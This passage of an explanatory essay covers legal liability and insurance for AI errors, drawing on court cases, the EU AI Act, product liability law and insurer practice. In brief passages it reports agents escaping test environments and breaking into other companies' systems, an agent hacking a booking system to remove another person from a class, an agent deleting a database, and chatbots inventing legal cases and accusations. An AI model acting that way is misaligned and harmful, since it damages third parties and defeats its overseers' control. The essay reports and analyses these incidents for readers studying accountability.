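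Generative models are harder to fit into this system. A program that looks for strokes has few possible outputs, but a chatbot can word its advice in countless ways, give different advice when a patient repeats a question, or discuss an illness outside its intended use. By late 2024 the FDA had authorised nearly 1,000 devices that used AI, but none that used a large language model. Its digital health advisers met that November to discuss how to evaluate generative devices before and after release. When they met a year later to consider a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression, the FDA had still not authorised any generative device for mental health.

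Doctors can nevertheless use language models that the FDA has never reviewed. Under a 2016 law, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals does not count as a medical device if the professionals can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach further to include some programs that offer a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

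For this software, the law relies on a responsible professional instead of a measured error rate. That is reasonable when a doctor can look up the guideline behind a suggested dose, but much less so when the doctor has two minutes and the program has summarised 300 pages of records, because checking that the summary left nothing out means reading all the records.

### Law: the person who signs

Lawyers can use almost any software, however unreliable, because their professional duties apply to the finished work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted its answer that it was. The lawyers stood by the cases even after the airline said it couldn't find them. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm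 a total of $5,000.

Castel did not object to lawyers using reliable AI, and he needed no new rule to punish these lawyers. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The lawyer has the same duty whether a mistake came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or the lawyer's own memory. The High Court in London took a similar view in June 2025, when a solicitor had relied on his client's research. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist, and the court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

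This hasn't stopped invented citations. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI hallucinations had passed 1,000 cases by spring 2026. Many involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence that a regulator could take away. Courts are catching a lot of invented material, but the count doesn't measure how much they miss or what share of filings contain it.

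Invented citations sometimes come close to misleading a judge. In May 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge managing part of a case against the insurer State Farm, wrote that a brief's citations had persuaded him, or at least interested him, until he looked them up and found that some did not exist. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. Later that year, two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI in preparing rulings that contained serious errors.

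Small fines may not make checking worthwhile. Suppose checking a brief takes $500 of a lawyer's time, 5% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and courts notice half of those. A $5,000 fine then costs a lawyer who doesn't check an average of only $125 per brief, so the rest of the deterrent has to come from the threat to the lawyer's reputation and licence. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, decided that fines were not enough of a deterrent. She removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referred them to the state bar, which can discipline lawyers.

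Society accepts imperfect work from lawyers and surgeons on a different basis. It lets them work because they have trained for years, must follow professional standards, and can lose their licence and their living if they are careless. They don't have to prove a failure rate before starting a job. Programmers mostly have no such licence, which is one reason a judge refused to recognise "computer malpractice" in the Chatlos case. A language model has no licence either, so a professional who uses one has to answer for its work.

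A signature protects the public only if the signer can realistically check the work. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a few minutes, but confirming that it supports the argument takes longer, and confirming that the brief omits no important case may mean doing the research again. When people review agents' actions one after another, they miss most of the dangerous ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. Punishing that person may satisfy the public without preventing the next mistake.

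### Are AI mistakes harder to catch?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different From Human Mistakes* (2025), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that institutions have learned to deal with human error because it follows patterns. People make more mistakes when they are tired or when a subject is near the edge of their knowledge, and they often know when they are unsure. Hospitals and businesses have built precautions around these patterns, such as marking the correct limb before surgery and recording each transaction twice. According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model's mistakes are scattered across easy and hard subjects, and its absurd answers can sound as confident as its correct ones.

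This matters because a checker can rarely examine everything. Suppose a person answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong, 16 of them among the 100 hardest. A supervisor who checks those 100 will find 16 mistakes. If a model also gets 20 wrong, but its mistakes are spread evenly over the 1,000 questions, the supervisor will find about two by checking any 100 and would have to check about 800 to find 16.

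Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make mistakes more like those people make, or designing new checks for the mistakes models make now. One such check is to ask a model the same question many times in different ways and combine the answers, which is feasible because a model, unlike a person, won't lose patience.

AI mistakes have patterns, though not always ones a human supervisor would expect, and Schneier and Sanders are too pessimistic about finding them. Models hallucinate more about facts that are rare in their training text, and models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Developers can measure these weaknesses and direct checks towards them. Schneier and Sanders may also be too optimistic about repeated questioning as a remedy, because it won't remove errors that a model makes consistently.

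Invented citations suggest that whether a mistake can be checked against an independent record matters more than whether it looks human. A fake case can fool an experienced judge, but a clerk can expose it by searching a database, without understanding why the model invented it. If a model wrongly advises a client to accept a settlement, no database contains the right answer.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires both technical measures and human oversight. It treats systems used for certain important decisions, such as hiring, granting credit or marking exams, as high-risk. It also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. In aviation, the Act mostly works through EASA, whose proposed specifications respond to the Act's requirements.

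The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how its maker measured it. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or require identical outputs. A system that makes the wrong decision in 2% of cases every month might count as consistent, even if nobody can predict which cases it will get wrong. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what the system is for.

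Makers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them. Supervisors need to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to reject its output or stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This should catch some careless mistakes, but both people may be wrong if they look at the same misleading photograph.

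These duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judge research the law and apply it to a case, but not the same program when a lawyer uses it to write a brief.

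## 2024 to 2026: who pays when an agent is wrong

The EU AI Act sets duties for the companies that make and use high-risk systems, but it does not provide compensation for people harmed by those systems. Those people have to rely mainly on contract, negligence and product liability law, which left customers with most of the losses from ordinary bugs. Judges have begun to apply these areas of law to chatbots and agents. Most of the early rulings concern false statements, because agents that act on their own are newer and lawsuits take years.

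### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. While booking a flight from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt applied six days later and Air Canada refused, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

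In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot's statements were accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

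Moffatt needed no technical evidence, because a screenshot proved what the chatbot had told him. Nobody had to explain why it gave that answer or reproduce it. Air Canada did not describe how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released.

Legal writers did not think the ruling went very far. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, called it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley's message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal found a lack of reasonable care without examining what care the airline had taken, which comes close to making a company liable for every false answer. It also did not decide whether a disclaimer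 would have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

### Warnings about errors

A judge in Georgia asked for much more evidence in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after further requests it produced a summary in which the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. ChatGPT had invented the accusation. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established this within about an hour and a half and never published the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

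OpenAI won in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's reasons at length. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters had also admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

The judge's reasoning on negligence matters more for agents. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would hallucinate. The judge replied that this argument would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took". Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. Goldman, who teaches internet law, pointed out that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard, so it will usually meet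 it.

Goldman also thought that lawsuits of this kind have no future if warnings are enough to defeat defamation claims. A commentator for the American Enterprise Institute saw a benefit, because the ruling gives companies a reason to be open about their products' flaws. The ruling may be narrower than either suggests, since it depended on what this particular reader knew. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

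A warning that output may be inaccurate works only if someone can question the output before it does harm. When an agent sends a payment, the money may be gone before anyone has read the output.

### When an app is a product

Two days after the ruling for OpenAI, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. Megan Garcia's teenage son, Sewell, had died by suicide after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that imitates fictional people. Garcia sued for negligence and product liability, and the company argued that its app was a service, not a product.

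American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, which is why the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia won its case. Garcia complained partly about what the characters had written, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to report problems. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She cited a Florida case in which a judge had treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the app, hit someone.

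*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, also on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is strong for a chatbot, whose whole purpose is to produce words, but weaker for an agent that pays bills, since a transfer to the wrong account doesn't express an idea.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman feared that this could make any company that supplies a language model liable for whatever others build with it, even without proof of carelessness, which is called strict liability. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

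### Who acts when an agent acts

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on an agent's actions rather than its words. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an agent called the Assistant that can shop in a user's own Amazon account. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself and broke Amazon's terms of service, and it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order.

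The result depended on how the agent worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for using the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges wrote that the agent, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person", and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers.

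The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it did not address whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the agent's actions in other contexts, including negligence and similar claims. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still enforce its terms against its own users. Perplexity's success may therefore leave its customers more exposed to liability.

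The reasoning also weakens as agents become more independent. According to the opinion, the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of its user and Perplexity's servers (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Cooley advises developers that a company might still count as the one accessing a website if it has more control over its agent or if its servers contact the site directly.

None of these decisions holds the software itself responsible. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has also refused to regard agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Responsibility could still fall on the developer, the business that uses the agent, or the person who gave it the task.

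### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Conway had to work out from older cases whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and older ones stay under rules from 1985.

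Member states must all pass laws to implement a directive by the same date. If a state is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person cannot rely on the directive alone against a private company.

Under the directive, claimants must show that they suffered damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* predicts that the directive will make compensation easier to obtain. The directive's rules of evidence are a large part of the reason.

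Suppose a hospital's agent orders ten times the correct dose of a drug for a patient, but orders the right dose whenever anyone runs it again. Once the patient presents a plausible claim, a judge can order the maker to disclose its records. If the maker refuses, the judge must presume that the agent was defective. The judge must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect is likely. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The British sub-postmasters faced almost the opposite presumption, that the computer was right.

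No contract term can exclude this liability, but it covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. Businesses cannot claim, so the directive would not have helped PocketOS after an agent deleted its database. It also excludes purely financial losses, so it does not cover most wrong payments.

The European Commission had proposed a second directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove negligence. Under its presumption of causality, claimants who had shown fault and harm would not have had to prove the link between them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, leaving those claims to national law.

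Congress has considered bills both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against developers and restrict their use of contracts to avoid it. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when a professional such as a doctor used the system, provided they had published certain details about it. Axios reports that the main federal law specific to AI is still the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

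### One wrong payment in a thousand

Three proposals for dividing the loss are easier to compare using a single case. Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. The agent makes 10,000 payments a year and sends about ten of them to the wrong account. Each wrong payment loses a client $2,000 that nobody can recover. When the firm runs the agent again on the same bill, the agent pays the right account.

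In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing law can handle these harms with adjustments, because agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume. Their developers choose the training data and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through the price. Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), adds that negligence law has dealt with uncertain causes before, particularly in medicine.

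American law distinguishes a design defect, where the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, from a manufacturing defect, where something went wrong in production. Only a manufacturing defect makes the maker liable no matter how careful it was. Herbosch expects courts to treat most AI errors as design defects, because they come from training. Courts would then ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it prevented. If an automatic check of account numbers costs $5,000 a year and stops eight of the ten errors, it saves $16,000, and a product without it is probably defective. Paying someone $3 to confirm each payment would cost $30,000 to save the remaining $4,000, so nobody has to do it. Two clients a year would still lose $2,000 each and receive no compensation.

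Herbosch would close part of this gap by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. A bottler is liable for the one bottle in 1,000 that explodes, even if the factory is well run. The comparison is imperfect because the exploding bottle is physically different from the other 999, while the same model made both the right payments and the wrong one. The proposal would help clients if an expert could trace the errors to bad data, but much less if the model had happened to sample a bad token.

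Bank records prove that a payment went astray. It is harder to prove that more care would have prevented that particular error. Courts ordinarily ask whether carelessness was more likely than not to be the cause, and then award everything or nothing. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases, which multiplies the loss by the probability that carelessness caused it:

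| Error rate with reasonable care | Yearly loss due to carelessness | Award under the ordinary rule | Award for loss of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $16,000 of $20,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| 1 in 1,500 | $6,667 of $20,000 | Nothing | $6,667 |

Under loss of chance, the developer pays for the harm its carelessness caused, even though nobody knows which clients would otherwise have escaped harm. The rule may work better for agents than for patients, because experts can run a careful version and a careless version of an agent many times and compare their error rates. But to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one error in 1,000 from one in 1,500, they would need nearly 120,000 runs of each version, and no client would pay for that in a dispute over $2,000.

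Judges may not always need such tests. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances alone. A wrong payment by an agent could support a similar inference, but it would be weaker evidence if carefully built agents also sometimes made wrong payments.

The developer's disclaimer binds the bookkeeping firm, as Timberline's licence bound Mortenson, but not the clients, who never agreed to it. The clients have lost only money, however, so the rule against recovering purely financial loss may still defeat a negligence or product liability claim. In Herbosch's view, a user who understands a product's error rate and recklessly relies on the product should be responsible for the result. If the developer specifically warns the firm that one payment in 1,000 may go wrong, responsibility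 shifts towards the firm, but the clients can still claim against someone.

Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that courts should examine the people who create and manage AI systems rather than the systems themselves. The case for this is strongest when a failure can't be reproduced. Nobody can point to the fault in a model's weights, but developers' records can show whether they tested the agent on realistic bills, looked into earlier complaints and limited which accounts it could pay. A careless decision, such as releasing an update without repeating the payment tests, then takes the place of a defect. Investigators already look for this kind of evidence. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its model's break-in at Hugging Face.

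Claimants would still need to know what counts as reasonable care, and Walters lost partly because he had no evidence of that. Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Juries may be less forgiving than judges. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

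Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the deeper problem that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk to other people. In the bookkeeping case, a developer that had installed every worthwhile safeguard would owe nothing for the last two errors, and the clients would bear the losses. Disclaimers would be no more binding on the clients than before, though a developer might point to clear warnings as part of its care.

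**The agent as an employee.** An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents the same way, as legal agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. If companies were liable for harm caused by their staff but not by their software, they would have a reason to replace people with AI.

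This works best for the clients. They don't need to find a defect or reproduce the failure, because the bank record shows that the firm's agent sent their money to the wrong account. A judge would ask whether a human bookkeeper who did the same would have been careless, and the answer would usually be yes. The firm would owe $20,000 a year, or $2 a payment, which it could compare with the cost of employing people and include in its fees. The developer's disclaimer would not affect the clients' claim. The firm could put a disclaimer in its own contracts with clients, but that would not bind a stranger whom the agent harmed.

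The comparison is less convincing when the user is a consumer. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Employers are generally not liable for what employees do entirely outside the job, and it is not obvious that this user should be liable for a hack he did not request. It seems sensible here to apply Herbosch's principle that users' responsibility should increase with their ability to understand the risk.

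Consumers may also lose money. Visa and OpenAI are developing agents that make purchases for people, and Schneier asks why anyone would trust these agents if Visa won't take responsibility for unwanted purchases. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but the limit does not cover use by someone the cardholder has authorised. It is unclear whether the limit covers a mistaken purchase by an authorised agent.

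When a business uses an agent, the three proposals can work together. The business could compensate its clients first, then claim from the developer if the agent was defective or its builders were careless. This gives the clients a defendant they can identify and leaves the technical dispute to companies that can better afford it. But if the contract between those companies caps the developer's liability at the subscription fee, the business will bear most of the loss and will want insurance.

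### What insurers did in 2026

Until recently, many businesses were insured against AI errors without anyone planning it, because standard policies did not mention AI and so covered losses from it like any others. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" cover that insurers discovered in their ordinary policies about twenty years ago. Insurers responded to that discovery by excluding computer attacks from those policies and selling separate cover for them.

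Insurers are now doing much the same with AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most American liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG4047, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include any trained system that can create text, images or code. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusion reaches. For example, if an engineer used a language model to draft part of a design and the finished machine injured someone, the insurer and the customer could disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI.

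Insurers wrote their cyber policies with human attackers in mind. After agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing the wording of these policies, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). They have to decide whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as an attacker, and who is liable for what it does. Reuters also reports that companies including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell new policies for AI risks such as hallucinations and models that perform worse than promised.

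To set a price, an insurer multiplies the chance of a loss by its likely size, then adds its costs and a margin. It has decades of claims data for fire and theft. Suppose it has covered 300 businesses that use agents for one year and received no claims. By the rule for clean runs, it can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of a claim is below about 1%. If a typical claim would cost $1 million, the fair price before costs could be anything from almost nothing to $10,000. Waiting for more data helps less than it would with fire, because the count starts again with each new model.

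Shared models create a larger problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims is below 0.2%. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a bad update makes every copy fail. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but most years have no claims, and about one year in 100 has 1,000 claims, for $1 billion. An insurer that charged only enough to cover the average would go bankrupt that year. Real businesses fall between these extremes because they give their agents different tools and tasks, but even models from different companies share many errors. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes an entire faulty production run,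 so that one defect leads to thousands of identical claims.

Insurers can limit this risk by capping what they pay for any one event and by trying to choose careful customers. Underwriters now ask AI companies for records of bias tests and for their human review procedures, according to *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich. The answers can become binding promises that an insurer later uses to refuse a claim. A business that declares that a person reviews every payment could lose its cover if that person approves them all out of habit.
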